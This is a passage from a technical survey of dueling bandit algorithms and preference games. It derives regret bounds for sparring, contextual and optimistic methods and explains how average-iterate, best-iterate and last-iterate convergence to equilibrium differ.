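- Since P(a_t,b_t) + P(b_t,a_t) = 0, the payoffs that the algorithms actually earned cancel when we add the two regrets. What remains is the sum of P(i,a_t) + P(i,b_t).

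Half of this last sum is the learner's total against i. Choosing the best i for the whole run gives

fixed-comparator regret ≤ ½ × (row's regret + column's regret).

Good adversarial bandit algorithms have regret of order √(KT), so sparring does too. The argument uses only skew-symmetry. Dudík and colleagues point out that their bound still holds if an adversary changes the preferences every round.

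For Tsallis-INF, a more recent alternative to Exp3, *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an expected regret bound of 8√(KT) + 2 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With ten items and a million duels, the bound is about 25,300, or 0.025 per round. The best single item would therefore have won at most about 51.3% of duels against the items shown.

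No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(KT) on every preference matrix. Suppose that one item beats all the others by a small margin ε and that the others tie. Detecting this margin takes about 1/ε² duels per item, or K/ε² in total. When ε = √(K/T), the search takes all T rounds. The learner loses about ε per round, so its total regret is about εT = √(KT). This matrix has a Condorcet winner, so the √T lower bound holds even if we assume that one exists.

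### Faster rates for easier matrices

In the hard case, the margin shrinks as the run length T grows. If the matrix instead stays fixed and has a Condorcet winner, regret can grow as slowly as log T. An algorithm can achieve this by searching for the winner until the chance of a mistake is at most 1/T, then showing the chosen item against itself for the rest of the run. A mistake adds at most one point of regret per round, so it adds at most (1/T) × T = 1 to the expected regret. The search needs a number of duels proportional to log T, because each additional duel reduces the chance of error by a constant factor.

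Wang and Ding search for the Condorcet winner with knockout tournaments. The learner starts with an arbitrary champion and divides the other items into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The items in each group play a tournament, and the winner challenges the champion. The Condorcet winner only has to win its own matches, so cycles among the other items don't prevent the learner from finding it. For fixed margins, the expected number of duels grows linearly with the number of items, K. If the learner then shows the champion against itself, strong regret is of order K log T. For weak regret, the learner keeps the champion in one slot and tests challengers in the other. These tests add no weak regret once the champion is the Condorcet winner. The learner also makes the tests stricter over time, so total weak regret stays bounded however long the run lasts. The analysis assumes either that no two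 items are tied or that a lower bound on the winner's margins is known.

Sparring can also achieve logarithmic regret without a separate search phase. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, prove this for two copies of Tsallis-INF. Let c be a Condorcet winner that beats item i by Δ(i), and let x_t(i) and y_t(i) be the probabilities that row and column choose i. Let S be the sum of their expected regrets against c. By the sparring calculation,

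S = sum over t and i of Δ(i) × [x_t(i) + y_t(i)], in expectation.

Tsallis-INF also has an upper bound that shrinks as the players concentrate on one item. For some constant M,

S ≤ M × sum over t and i ≠ c of [√x_t(i) + √y_t(i)] / √t, in expectation.

Since S = 2S − S, we can bound S by applying the upper bound to 2S and the exact formula to the S being subtracted. For each round t, player and losing item i, the contribution is then at most 2M√x/√t − Δ(i)x, where x is the probability of choosing that item. This is at most M²/(Δ(i)t) for every x. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so S is at most of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ(i). Ito and colleagues also prove that no reasonable algorithm can do better in this case.

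Without a Condorcet winner, regret can depend on the number of items in the equilibrium. In *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016) studied matrices with a unique von Neumann winner that uses only s of the K items. Their algorithm, Sparse Sparring, has regret of order √(sT), plus a constant that depends on the matrix. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes the algorithm as running two copies of an Exp3 variant against each other while dropping items unlikely to belong to the equilibrium.

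With 1,000 items and an equilibrium that uses three of them, replacing √(KT) by √(sT) reduces the main term by a factor of about 18. The reduction is much smaller when the equilibrium uses many items, typically a factor of around 1.4 in the random coin-toss games with ten items, where the equilibrium uses five on average. The matrix-dependent constant can also dominate the bound in a short run, before the algorithm has enough data to identify which items to drop.

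Two copies of Tsallis-INF achieve a similar result without dropping anything. For a preference game, the bound on each player's regret becomes, up to a constant factor,

√(2(s − 1)T) + 2ω log(KT/ω²),

where s is the number of items in an equilibrium that uses as many as possible. The quantity ω is the sum of 1/Δ(i) over the unused items, with Δ(i) now the margin by which the equilibrium beats item i. (If ω is so large that the logarithm falls below 1, it counts as 1.) In the earlier budget example, the equilibrium uses proposals W, X and Y and beats the unused proposal Z by 0.65, so ω is about 1.5. Unlike the analysis of Sparse Sparring, this one doesn't require a unique equilibrium. When s is 1, the square-root term disappears and the logarithmic bound returns.

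A second bound in the same paper has a √T term that is smaller when the equilibrium concentrates its probability on fewer items. The term grows with the sum of the square roots of the equilibrium probabilities, minus 1. That sum minus 1 is 0.69 for the A–B–C equilibrium and 0.19 for one that gives 98% to one item and 1% to each of two others. The √T term can therefore be much smaller for a game that almost has a Condorcet winner, but the bound also includes a logarithmic term whose constant may be large.

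### Competing with the best reply

Sparring controls regret against a fixed item. Saha and Krishnamurthy say it also has best-response regret of order √(KT), but the theorem they cite, by Dudík and colleagues, covers only a fixed comparator. The repeating schedule of A, B and C shows that low regret against a fixed item doesn't imply low best-response regret.

Saha and Krishnamurthy describe a method, adapted from research on multi-step games, that does control best-response regret. The learner keeps an estimate of each margin, together with a confidence width that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n duels between the pair. It then gives both players the benefit of the doubt by setting

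U(i,j) = estimated P(i,j) + width(i,j).

The row player's payoff is U(i,j), and the column player's is U(j,i). The estimates cancel when we add the two payoffs, but the widths do not, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game can be computationally hard. The learner instead uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which it can find quickly by linear programming. This is a joint distribution over pairs of items in which neither player can gain by committing to a fixed item before the draw.

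As long as the confidence widths are valid, the proof is short:

- An item's true margin is never above its optimistic margin U. By the equilibrium condition, no item's average margin over the column player's choices can exceed the row player's expected payoff, which is the average of U(a,b) over the pairs drawn.
- In the same way, no item's average margin over the row player's choices can exceed the average of U(b,a).
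- Since U(a,b) + U(b,a) = 2 × width(a,b), the best-response regret for the round is at most the expected width of the pair shown.

A round can therefore have large regret only if the learner is still uncertain about the pair it shows, and the duel reduces that uncertainty. A pair shown n times contributes about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n to the regret, which is less than 2√n. Roughly K²/2 pairs share the T duels, so the total is of order K√T, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound has the best possible dependence on T, but it grows faster with K than the sparring bound.

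### Preferences that depend on context

People's preferences usually depend on context, such as the prompt being answered or the search query. In a *contextual* dueling bandit, the learner sees the context before it chooses two items. A policy is a rule that picks an item for each context. Dudík and colleagues extend the game by comparing whole policies instead of items. The margin between two policies is their average margin over contexts, so a von Neumann winner is a random choice of policy that beats or ties every policy being considered. Regret is now the learner's shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight.

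Sparring still works in this setting, and with N policies its regret is of order √(KT log(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Because N appears only inside the logarithm, a huge list of policies adds little to the number of duels needed. For example, there are 10^20 ways to assign one of ten items to each of twenty contexts, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 46. Such a list is still an obstacle computationally, because the algorithm stores and updates a weight for every policy.

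Dudík and colleagues avoid this by assuming access to a *classification oracle*, a program that finds the policy with the lowest total loss when given the loss of each item in each past context. Their learner first shows random pairs for m rounds, then computes an approximate von Neumann winner and uses it for the rest of the run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, exploration adds about m to the regret, and the remaining error adds about K/√m per round. The best balance is m = (KT)^(2/3), so regret grows as T^(2/3), which is worse than √T. The algorithm's simplicity is still useful in practice, because many large companies' systems can't easily update an exploration strategy after every click.

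Saha and Krishnamurthy recover the √T rate with the algorithm MinMaxDB. It assumes *realizability*, which means that the learner's family of functions from contexts to preference matrices contains the true function. An online regression oracle predicts the margin of each possible duel, then updates its predictions using the result of the duel that takes place. Its total squared error over the run must be at most a known amount E above that of the best function in the family.

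In each round, MinMaxDB collects the predicted margins Y(i,j) for the current context and looks for a strategy p that satisfies, for every item i,

sum over j of Y(i,j) × p(j) + 2/(γ × p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

It then draws both items independently from p. The parameter γ controls exploration. The first term is item i's predicted margin against the strategy, and the second is large when the learner rarely chooses i. The learner must therefore give any item that the predictions favour a reasonable chance of appearing. Rearranging the condition shows that an item with a predicted loss of L against the strategy needs a probability of at least 2/(5K + γL). With ten items and γ = 1,000, an item predicted to tie with the strategy gets at least 4%, and one predicted to lose by 0.4 gets at least 0.44%.

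The minimax theorem guarantees that some p satisfies the condition. The proof relies mainly on the predictions being skew-symmetric, which means that a strategy has a predicted margin of zero against itself. The best-response regret for a round is then at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error. Summing over T rounds gives a bound of 5KT/γ + γE/4, where E is the total expected squared prediction error. The γ that minimizes this bound gives √(5KTE).

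For a finite family of F possible functions, the regret bound is of order √(KT log F). If predictions are linear in d features, it is √(dKT), up to a logarithmic factor. Without contexts it is about √(K³T), so MinMaxDB is mainly useful when the preferences have some structure that the regression can learn. Realizability is also a demanding assumption. If the family doesn't contain the true preferences, best-response regret may have to grow in proportion to T, although sparring still competes with the best policy on its list.

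*Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) replaces the online oracle with an offline one, which fits a function to a batch of past data, as ordinary machine-learning software does. The paper proves a best-response regret bound of order K√T for K items and extends the method to continuous sets of items with a bound of order √(dT). Both bounds ignore logarithmic factors.

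These results also require an assumption called "Idempotent Best-Response". Hait and colleagues point out that, without contexts, this assumption restricts the theorem to a subset of games in which a single item is an equilibrium strategy. It therefore excludes the A–B–C cycle. They add that fitting a function within this restricted class is unlikely to be computationally efficient.

The reason for this assumption is a difficulty that Saha and Krishnamurthy identified in 2021. Suppose item 1 always beats item 2 and ties with item 3, while item 2 beats item 3 by some tiny unknown margin. The only way to measure how good item 3 is against its best reply is to duel it with item 2, which is a terrible item to show. A learner can keep its regret low by playing item 1 and never measuring that margin. But the proofs for many efficient contextual bandit algorithms rely on estimating the regret of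 every policy accurately, which in this game would itself cause high regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret without realizability.

### Nash regret and opponents outside the learner's control

In other games, the learner chooses only one of the two items and an opponent chooses the other. *Nash regret* then measures how far the learner's total payoff falls short of the value of the game:

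Nash regret = T × (value of the game) − expected total payoff.

Nash regret is a weaker standard than ordinary bandit regret, which compares the learner's performance with that of the best single item against the opponent's actual choices. Against arbitrary opponents, ordinary regret must grow at least as fast as √T in the worst case. Nash regret can grow much more slowly because the learner doesn't have to fully exploit an opponent's mistakes.

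In 2026, Ito and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret bounds for a still weaker standard, the payoff that the best single item can guarantee. In the A–B–C game, that item is C, which never loses by more than 0.2 on average. A learner that lost by 0.2 in every round would have no regret by this standard but a Nash regret of 0.2T.

In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) proved that a learner who can see what the opponent plays can achieve Nash regret of order log² T in every finite zero-sum game, against any opponent. Earlier work had achieved this only for games with two choices per player, or when the learner sees noisy values for the whole payoff matrix in every round. Zhang's result holds even if the opponent knows the matrix and the learner's current mixed strategy, and even if the game has several equilibria.

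The main difficulty is that the opponent chooses which columns of the matrix the learner observes. If the learner played the equilibrium of its estimated matrix, the opponent could exploit the same small error repeatedly, and regret could grow as √T even in a two-by-two game. Zhang's algorithm keeps adjusting its strategy around the estimated equilibrium. An opponent that persistently favours some columns either gives the learner more data about them or creates an imbalance that the learner can exploit for extra payoff, which offsets the loss from estimation errors.

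The bound includes a constant that depends on the matrix, so it doesn't contradict the worst-case √T lower bounds. It also requires the learner to see the opponent's choices, since otherwise Nash regret of order √T is unavoidable even over a fixed, finite family of two-by-two games.

The value of a preference game is zero, so Nash regret is the learner's expected losses minus its expected wins. This is a sensible measure for a company whose search ranking competes with a rival's. It is useless when one learner picks both items, because each win for the row player is a loss for the column player and their regrets always sum to zero. In the A–B–C example, a learner that always shows A against C gives the row player a Nash regret of 0.6T and the column player −0.6T. If it always shows A against itself, both regrets are zero, even though people would choose C over A 80% of the time.

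## What low regret does and does not say about the current strategy

A regret bound limits the total regret over all rounds, but the strategy in any particular round, including the latest, may still be bad. If a developer stops the learning and releases the current strategy, even an excellent regret bound doesn't guarantee that strategy is any good.

### Four kinds of convergence

Suppose that in round t the learner draws the first item from a mixed strategy w_t and the second from u_t. The duality gap of this pair measures how far it is from equilibrium. Hait and colleagues distinguish four ways in which play over T rounds can approach equilibrium:

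- *Average-iterate convergence:* take the average of all the first player's strategies and the average of all the second player's. The gap of these two averages tends to zero.
- *Random-iterate convergence:* the average of the T gaps tends to zero, so a round picked at random probably has a small gap.
- *Best-iterate convergence:* the smallest of the T gaps tends to zero.
- *Last-iterate convergence:* the gap in round T itself tends to zero.

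Last-iterate convergence is stronger than random-iterate convergence, which is stronger than best-iterate convergence (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*). Random-iterate convergence also implies average-iterate convergence, because the gap of the average strategies is never larger than the average gap. Average-iterate and best-iterate convergence don't imply each other.

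The A–B–C game makes the differences visible. A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.2, C beats A by 0.6, and the equilibrium gives them probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Take the earlier learner that cycles through A, B, B, B, C, C, showing each item against itself. The gap is 1.2 when it shows A, 0.8 for B and 0.4 for C. After any number of full cycles, the four measures are:

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
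| Average iterate | 0 |
| Random iterate | 0.73 |
| Best iterate | 0.4 |
| Last iterate | 0.4 |

If a learner plays the equilibrium in the first round and then compares A with itself in every later round, its best gap stays at zero, but the gap of its average strategies rises towards 1.2.

### From regret to the duality gap

Two short calculations connect these measures to regret. Write P(w,u) for the expected margin when the players draw from w and u. After T rounds, the row player's regret against item i is the sum of P(i,u_t) − P(w_t,u_t), and the column player's regret against item j is the sum of P(w_t,u_t) − P(w_t,j). As in the proof for sparring, the payoffs that the players actually earned cancel when we add the two, which leaves the sum of P(i,u_t) − P(w_t,j). Margins are linear in each strategy, so this sum equals T × [P(i,ū) − P(w̄,j)], where w̄ and ū are the average strategies.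 Choosing the best i and the best j gives

row's regret + column's regret = T × gap(w̄,ū).

This is an equality, so low total regret is equivalent to a good pair of average strategies. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit the two-player result to Freund and Schapire (1999) and extend it to networks of players. Ito and colleagues use the equality for bandit feedback, with expected regret and expected average strategies. When two copies of Tsallis-INF spar over ten items for a million rounds, the earlier regret bound implies a gap below about 0.05 for the average strategies.

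A dueling learner chooses both items in each duel, so it can also pool the choices from both positions. Fixed-comparator regret, divided by T, is exactly the margin by which the best single item beats a random draw from everything the learner has shown so far. A learner with low fixed-comparator regret has therefore shown a good collection of items, regardless of what it is showing now.

Best-response regret works the same way, but one round at a time. Let v be the average of the strategies for the two positions, so that v(i) = ½[w(i) + u(i)]. The cost of the round is the largest value of ½[P(i,w) + P(i,u)], which equals the largest value of P(i,v). By skew-symmetry, that is half the gap when v plays against itself:

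cost of the round = ½ × gap(v,v).

The identity holds even if the learner draws the two items jointly. It also shows that best-response regret does not measure the difference between the two positions. In the A–B–C game, suppose the first item is drawn with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and the second with (0, 1/2, 1/2). Their average is the equilibrium, so the round adds no best-response regret, yet the gap between the two positions is 0.2. A service that tosses a coin to decide which position's answer to use would still be playing the equilibrium.

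Summing the second identity over rounds shows that best-response regret equals T/2 times the average gap of the pooled strategies. Fixed-comparator regret measures the gap of the average iterate, while best-response regret measures the expected gap of a randomly chosen iterate.

### Low regret with a bad latest round

No bound of order √T on either kind of regret guarantees that the last iterate is close to equilibrium. Suppose a learner plays the A–B–C equilibrium in every round except those whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it plays A against itself. Over a million rounds it does this 1,000 times, including in the last round. Each of these rounds adds 0.6 to best-response regret, for a total of 600, or 0.6√T. The average gap is 0.0012, but the gap in the last round is 1.2, the largest possible in this game when both players use the same strategy. These rounds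 become rarer but never stop, so the current strategy never converges.

Even logarithmic regret doesn't guarantee that the current strategy is good. Suppose a learner incurs regret of 0.6 in every round whose number is a power of two and none in the others. Its total regret over the first 1,048,576 rounds is only 12.6, from 21 bad rounds, but the last round is one of them. A bound on total best-response regret guarantees that the regret per round tends to zero only if the bound stays finite as the number of rounds grows, and even then it doesn't determine how fast.

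Well-known algorithms behave in much the same way. The upper confidence bound method, UCB, is a standard algorithm for ordinary bandits. In every round it plays the arm with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider a bonus of

√(log(2t²/δ) / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm and δ is the permitted probability of failure. While a poor arm sits unused, n stays the same but t keeps growing, so the bonus creeps up until the algorithm tries the arm again. Liu and colleagues prove that this never ends. Ignoring noise, an arm whose average reward is 0.4 below the best gets another turn each time t grows by about 8%. After a million rounds, the next bad choice comes roughly 83,000 rounds later. These choices contribute only about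 log T to the regret.

A variant called lil'UCB removes log t from the bonus and plays bad arms only finitely often, but it can still play them very late. Liu and colleagues show that on a two-armed problem without noise, at some round t the algorithm chooses an arm whose shortfall is at least of order t^(−1/4). Methods that permanently eliminate poor arms keep the shortfall below order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, if an arm is worse by 0.01, elimination methods last choose it around round 10,000, and lil'UCB around round 100 million.

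These proofs concern ordinary bandits, which are zero-sum games in which one player has a single option. Hait and colleagues cite them to explain why optimistic algorithms for games can achieve random-iterate convergence at rate t^(−1/2) and still lack a last-iterate guarantee. Preference games are a different special case, so the theorem doesn't directly cover dueling bandits. But the optimistic dueling method that controls best-response regret uses a similar bonus, and its regret proof doesn't rule out a bad choice late in the run.

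### Strategies that circle the equilibrium

The current strategy can keep cycling even without noise or exploration. *Multiplicative weights* is a relative of Exp3 for players who see the exact payoff of every item. After each round, it multiplies the probability of item i by e^(η × payoff of i) and rescales, where η is the step size. Suppose a learner runs it against its own current strategy x in the A–B–C game. When C is too common, B gains because it beats C. Then A gains at B's expense, C gains at A's, and the cycle repeats.

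The circle widens, which we can prove by measuring the distance from the equilibrium w to x with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of w(i) × log(w(i)/x(i)). One update changes it by

log Z − η × P(w,x), where Z is the sum of x(i) × e^(η × P(i,x)).

The equilibrium ties with every item here, so P(w,x) = 0. Since e^z > 1 + z for every nonzero z, Z is greater than 1 + η × P(x,x) = 1 unless every item ties with x. The distance therefore grows in every round unless the learner is already at equilibrium. With η = 0.1, each lap around the equilibrium takes about 314 rounds when the learner is close to it, and ends about 6% further out than it began.

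Regret stays low throughout. With a step size of order 1/√T, multiplicative weights has regret of order √T, so by the first identity the average strategy still converges. The average lies near the center of the circle that the current strategy traces, but the current strategy never moves inside that circle.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) tracks how such dynamics move a small cloud of starting points, described by the players' accumulated payoffs, in rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, each update multiplies the cloud's volume by about 1 plus a positive multiple of the squared step size. This expansion is the basis for the paper's claim of chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the analysis to almost all zero-sum games and finds that play doesn't stay within a reasonable distance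 of a fully mixed equilibrium. One of its main theorems excludes classical rock-paper-scissors, but the divergence calculation above covers that game.

*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when payoffs are random, play concentrates around deterministic choices, even though the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors requires randomizing. In one of its experiments, with ten strategies per player, a player's regret still grew only roughly as √t.

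One remedy, *optimistic* multiplicative weights, counts the latest payoff twice, as a forecast of the next one. It converges in the last iterate in games with a unique equilibrium, but it can be slow. Cai, Farina and colleagues study two-by-two games in which one player's equilibrium strategy uses one option with a tiny probability of about δ. Even when the players see exact payoffs, the gap at some point stays above a fixed constant for roughly 1/δ consecutive rounds. If δ is chosen to suit the length of the run, T, the average gap is at least of order 1/log T. The best iterate has a much smaller gap, of order T^(−1/6), in every two-by-two game whose equilibrium uses all the options. Knowing that an algorithm converges in the last iterate can therefore be of very little use without a rate that holds for every game.

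### What a last-iterate rate adds up to

A last-iterate guarantee implies a regret bound, since we can sum it over rounds. Suppose the learner draws both items from the same strategy. If the gap in round t is at most 1/√t, the round adds at most half that amount to the regret, and the total after T rounds is at most √T. If the gap is at most t^(−1/4), the bound is (2/3) × T^(3/4). After a million rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and about 21,000. The slower guarantee therefore allows regret well above the √T that sparring achieves without a last-iterate guarantee.

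Convergence of the current strategy at a t^(−1/2) rate also does not guarantee logarithmic regret. Suppose one of two items beats the other by 0.4, and the learner shows the loser with probability 1/√t in each position. The gap is 0.8/√t, so it shrinks at the t^(−1/2) rate. Regret is about 0.8√T, or 800 after a million rounds, while good algorithms for a fixed game with a Condorcet winner have regret of only order log T.

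The situation is better in ordinary bandits, provided that the learner plays a single arm in each round. If the best arm leads by at least Δ, the learner must be playing it once the guarantee falls below Δ, and regret stops growing. Liu and colleagues use this to derive a regret bound of order 1/Δ for the t^(−1/2) rate, up to logarithmic factors. The argument fails for mixed strategies because their gaps can be arbitrarily small without being zero.

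The regret bounds obtained this way also hold only with high probability. If the algorithm has probability δ of permanently discarding the best arm, its expected regret grows in proportion to δT. Liu and colleagues note that no algorithm with their last-iterate guarantee for a fixed δ can keep *expected* regret sublinear for all T. A learner has to keep trying options that look bad if it must eventually recover from every mistake.

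Zhang's log² T bound on Nash regret is a third kind of guarantee. It concerns the payoff against the choices the opponent actually makes, so a learner can satisfy it with a strategy that a different opponent could exploit. Conversely, a learner whose strategy is off by about 1/√t in each round t may be converging and still lose a total on the order of √T to an opponent.

### The cost of not seeing the opponent's choice

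How fast can the last iterate converge under bandit feedback? Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, answer this for *uncoupled* players, each of whom sees only the result of a round and its own choice. Their proof uses a family of two-by-two games. Converted from losses to the row player's chance of winning, a game in the family looks like this:

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 |
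|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε |
| Row picks 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At equilibrium, the column player picks each option half the time, whatever ε is. The row player picks option 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 51.5% when ε = 0.01 and 48.5% when ε = −0.01. To play well, the row player must find out whether ε is positive or negative.

Suppose the column player picks option 1 with probability ½ + d. The row player then wins with probability

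- ½ − d/3 + 2dε if it picks option 1
- ½ + d/3 if it picks option 2.

The unknown ε appears only in the term 2dε. If the column player is exactly at equilibrium, d is zero and the row player wins half the time whatever it does and whatever ε is, so it learns nothing about ε however many rounds it plays. If the column player is only near equilibrium, the row player learns a little, but less the nearer the column player gets.

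The rate follows from balancing these two needs. To detect a shift of size dε in a win rate, the row player needs about 1/(dε)² rounds, so the sum of d² × ε² over the run has to reach some constant. If the column player could always pick the same option, d would be ½ and the row player could detect an ε of about T^(−1/2). But last-iterate convergence at rate t^(−κ) requires d to shrink at least that fast. The sum of d² is then of order T^(1−2κ), and the smallest detectable ε is about T^(κ−1/2). Until the row player knows the sign of ε, its strategy is off by an amount proportional to ε. T^(−κ) therefore can't be smaller than T^(κ−1/2), so κ is at most 1/4.

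A guarantee on the *expected* gap allows the column player to stay at equilibrium most of the time and occasionally make a large deviation. If it deviates with probability t^(−κ), the expected gap is still of order t^(−κ), but the sum of d² is now of order T^(1−κ). The same balance gives κ = 1/3. Fiegel and colleagues prove a general limit of t^(−1/(2+p)) for the p-th moment of the gap, with p between 0 and 2. This limit is t^(−1/3) for the expected gap (p = 1) and t^(−1/4) for p = 2, and the t^(−1/4) limit also applies to guarantees with high probability.

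| Rate | What it limits | Rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | average strategies | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | expected gap of the current strategies, opponent's choice hidden | 1 million |
| t^(−1/4) | gap of the current strategies with high probability, opponent's choice hidden | 100 million |

The constants in the theorem are tiny. For the expected gap, it rules out a guarantee of t^(−1/3)/472, which is about 0.00002 after a million rounds. The theorem therefore limits how fast a guarantee can shrink with t, but barely constrains the gap in a run of realistic length. The exponents are tight, since Fiegel and colleagues match them with a method in which the two players use a shared random seed to explore in the same rounds. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues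 (2026) then reach t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability in every round and without the shared seed.

The limit does not apply to a dueling learner because it chooses both items and knows which pair produced each result. In the game above, suppose the column player is exactly at equilibrium and the row player can see the column player's choices. The row player can then sort its results by the column player's option. With ε = 0.01, the row player's option 1 wins 34.3% of the time against option 1 and 65.7% against option 2. With ε = −0.01, it wins 32.3% and 67.7%. The overall win rate is 50% in both cases, but the row player can determine the sign of ε from the sorted results after about 1/ε² rounds.

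Sparring loses this advantage because each of its two algorithms learns only whether its own item won. The theorem's games aren't skew-symmetric, so the theorem doesn't directly prove that sparring is slow on preference matrices. Ito and colleagues show that when a Condorcet winner exists, two copies of Tsallis-INF converge in the last iterate at a rate of about T^(−1/2), with a constant that depends on the game and can be very large.

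Knowing both items in each comparison doesn't by itself ensure that the learner's current strategy is close to equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues observe that a learner could estimate every entry of the matrix to within about t^(−1/2) and play the equilibrium of its estimate, provided that each option gets a substantial share of the rounds. But a learner playing close to equilibrium may rarely choose poor items, even though the margins between poor items and good ones help determine where the equilibrium is. Hait and colleagues needed a new analysis to prove that a rate of t^(−1/2) is still achievable.

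### When the current strategy matters

Liu and colleagues motivate their guarantee with clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatments as evidence accumulates. It is hard to defend giving the thousandth patient a treatment that there was good reason to reject after the hundredth, even if such lapses are rare. The same concern applies to a chatbot that learns from its users, because a user receives an answer in every round of learning.

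This argument is weaker when harms add up. If each round affects a different person and a slightly worse answer does only slightly more harm, best-response regret already counts everyone, and a learner with log T regret may serve its users better than one with a t^(−1/2) last-iterate guarantee. The guarantee for the current strategy is worth the higher regret when a single bad round can do serious damage, or when the learning might stop at any moment. It matters least when paid raters supply the comparisons, because nobody depends on the answers the raters see and the developer needs only a good strategy at the end. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that the exploitation rounds in their explore-or-exploit method serve only to satisfy the guarantee and "have no practical use".

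For a short list of items, a developer who knows the release date can run sparring until then and release the average strategy. Cai, Luo and colleagues call this a trivial workaround, so they insist on guarantees that hold in every round. They also found a more general conversion, in which the players use the running average itself as their current strategy. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover the payoffs for the underlying algorithm by multiplying the payoffs in round t by t and subtracting t − 1 times those from the round before. With exact payoffs, the last iterate then converges as fast as the average did. With noisy results, multiplying by t magnifies the errors, and the rate they prove for bandit feedback is only about T^(−1/5).

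Neural networks make averaging harder, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't generally average their behaviour. For example, a model with one parameter θ might give answer X with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). It gives X 50% of the time at θ = 0 and 99.8% of the time at θ = 6, which averages to about 75%. But at the average parameter, θ = 3, it gives X 95% of the time. This difficulty is one of the main reasons Fiegel and colleagues, like many others, want the current strategy to converge.

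A developer can play the average of all past strategies by storing them and picking one at random to answer each request. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, without combining any parameters. A random sample of the stored versions also works. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 1,000 items, about 2,000 randomly chosen versions are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that no item's margin over the sample exceeds its margin over the full average by more than 0.1. That number doesn't depend on how long training lasted. But 2,000 copies of a large language model are expensive to keep available, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible answers. The developer could instead train one more network to imitate the mixture, though this would introduce some error.

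If the learner draws both items from the same strategy, low best-response regret lets the service pick one version at random and use it for every later request. When the average gap is 0.01, for example, at most a tenth of the versions can have a gap above 0.1, so the chosen version is probably good. Low fixed-comparator regret doesn't justify this, because after multiplicative weights has circled the A–B–C equilibrium for a long time, every recent version may be a poor strategy. The service would then have to keep all the versions and draw one at random for each request.

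## Algorithms whose current strategy provably converges

The lower bound for unseen actions does not rule out a dueling learner's current strategy converging at the t^(−1/2) rate, but that rate is difficult to reach because the learner can only judge an item by comparing it with its strongest opponent, which may be a terrible item to show. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can find out how good an arm is by playing it.

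### An item that only a bad item can test

The three-item game that Saha and Krishnamurthy used to explain the limits of contextual algorithms also shows the learner's main difficulty here, which is the small unknown margin ε by which item 2 beats item 3.

| Margin of row over column | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | ε |
| 3 | 0 | −ε | 0 |

If both players always pick item 3, the duality gap is 2ε, since each could gain ε by switching to item 2. To measure ε, the learner has to duel item 2 with item 3, and the gap of that pair is 1 + ε.

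Elimination methods, which achieve the t^(−1/2) rate in ordinary bandits, discard whatever the data have ruled out and explore the rest evenly. Hait and colleagues explain why this fails in games. A learner that eliminated pairs would soon discard the pair of item 2 against item 3, and could then never find out whether playing item 3 against itself has a gap of 0.002 or 0.2. The problem is more basic in the A–B–C game, where A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.6. Every pair of single items there has a gap of at least 0.4, so the learner would eventually discard all nine pairs.

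A gentler approach keeps every item but shows the worse-looking ones less often. For ordinary bandits, the usual proof shows that each arm's estimated shortfall is within a factor of two of its true shortfall, give or take an error of c/√T after T rounds. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a dueling learner can't estimate every item's shortfall this accurately without high regret. The estimated shortfall of item 3 would have to be at most 3c/√T in the game with ε = c/√T and at least 3.5c/√T in the game with ε = 8c/√T, so the learner could use it to tell the games apart. But telling them apart takes a number of duels between items 2 and 3 proportional to T/c². Each duel adds ½ to the regret against item 1, so regret grows in proportion to T.

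The game is easy to play well. Choosing item 1 or item 3 with equal probability is an equilibrium for any ε, because it ties with both items and beats item 2 by (1 − ε)/2. The mistake is to judge items or pairs one at a time, since even someone who knew every pair's gap exactly would learn little about a mixed strategy. For example, the A–B–C equilibrium has a gap of zero, although the pairs it draws have an average gap of 0.73.

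### Mixing in uniform exploration

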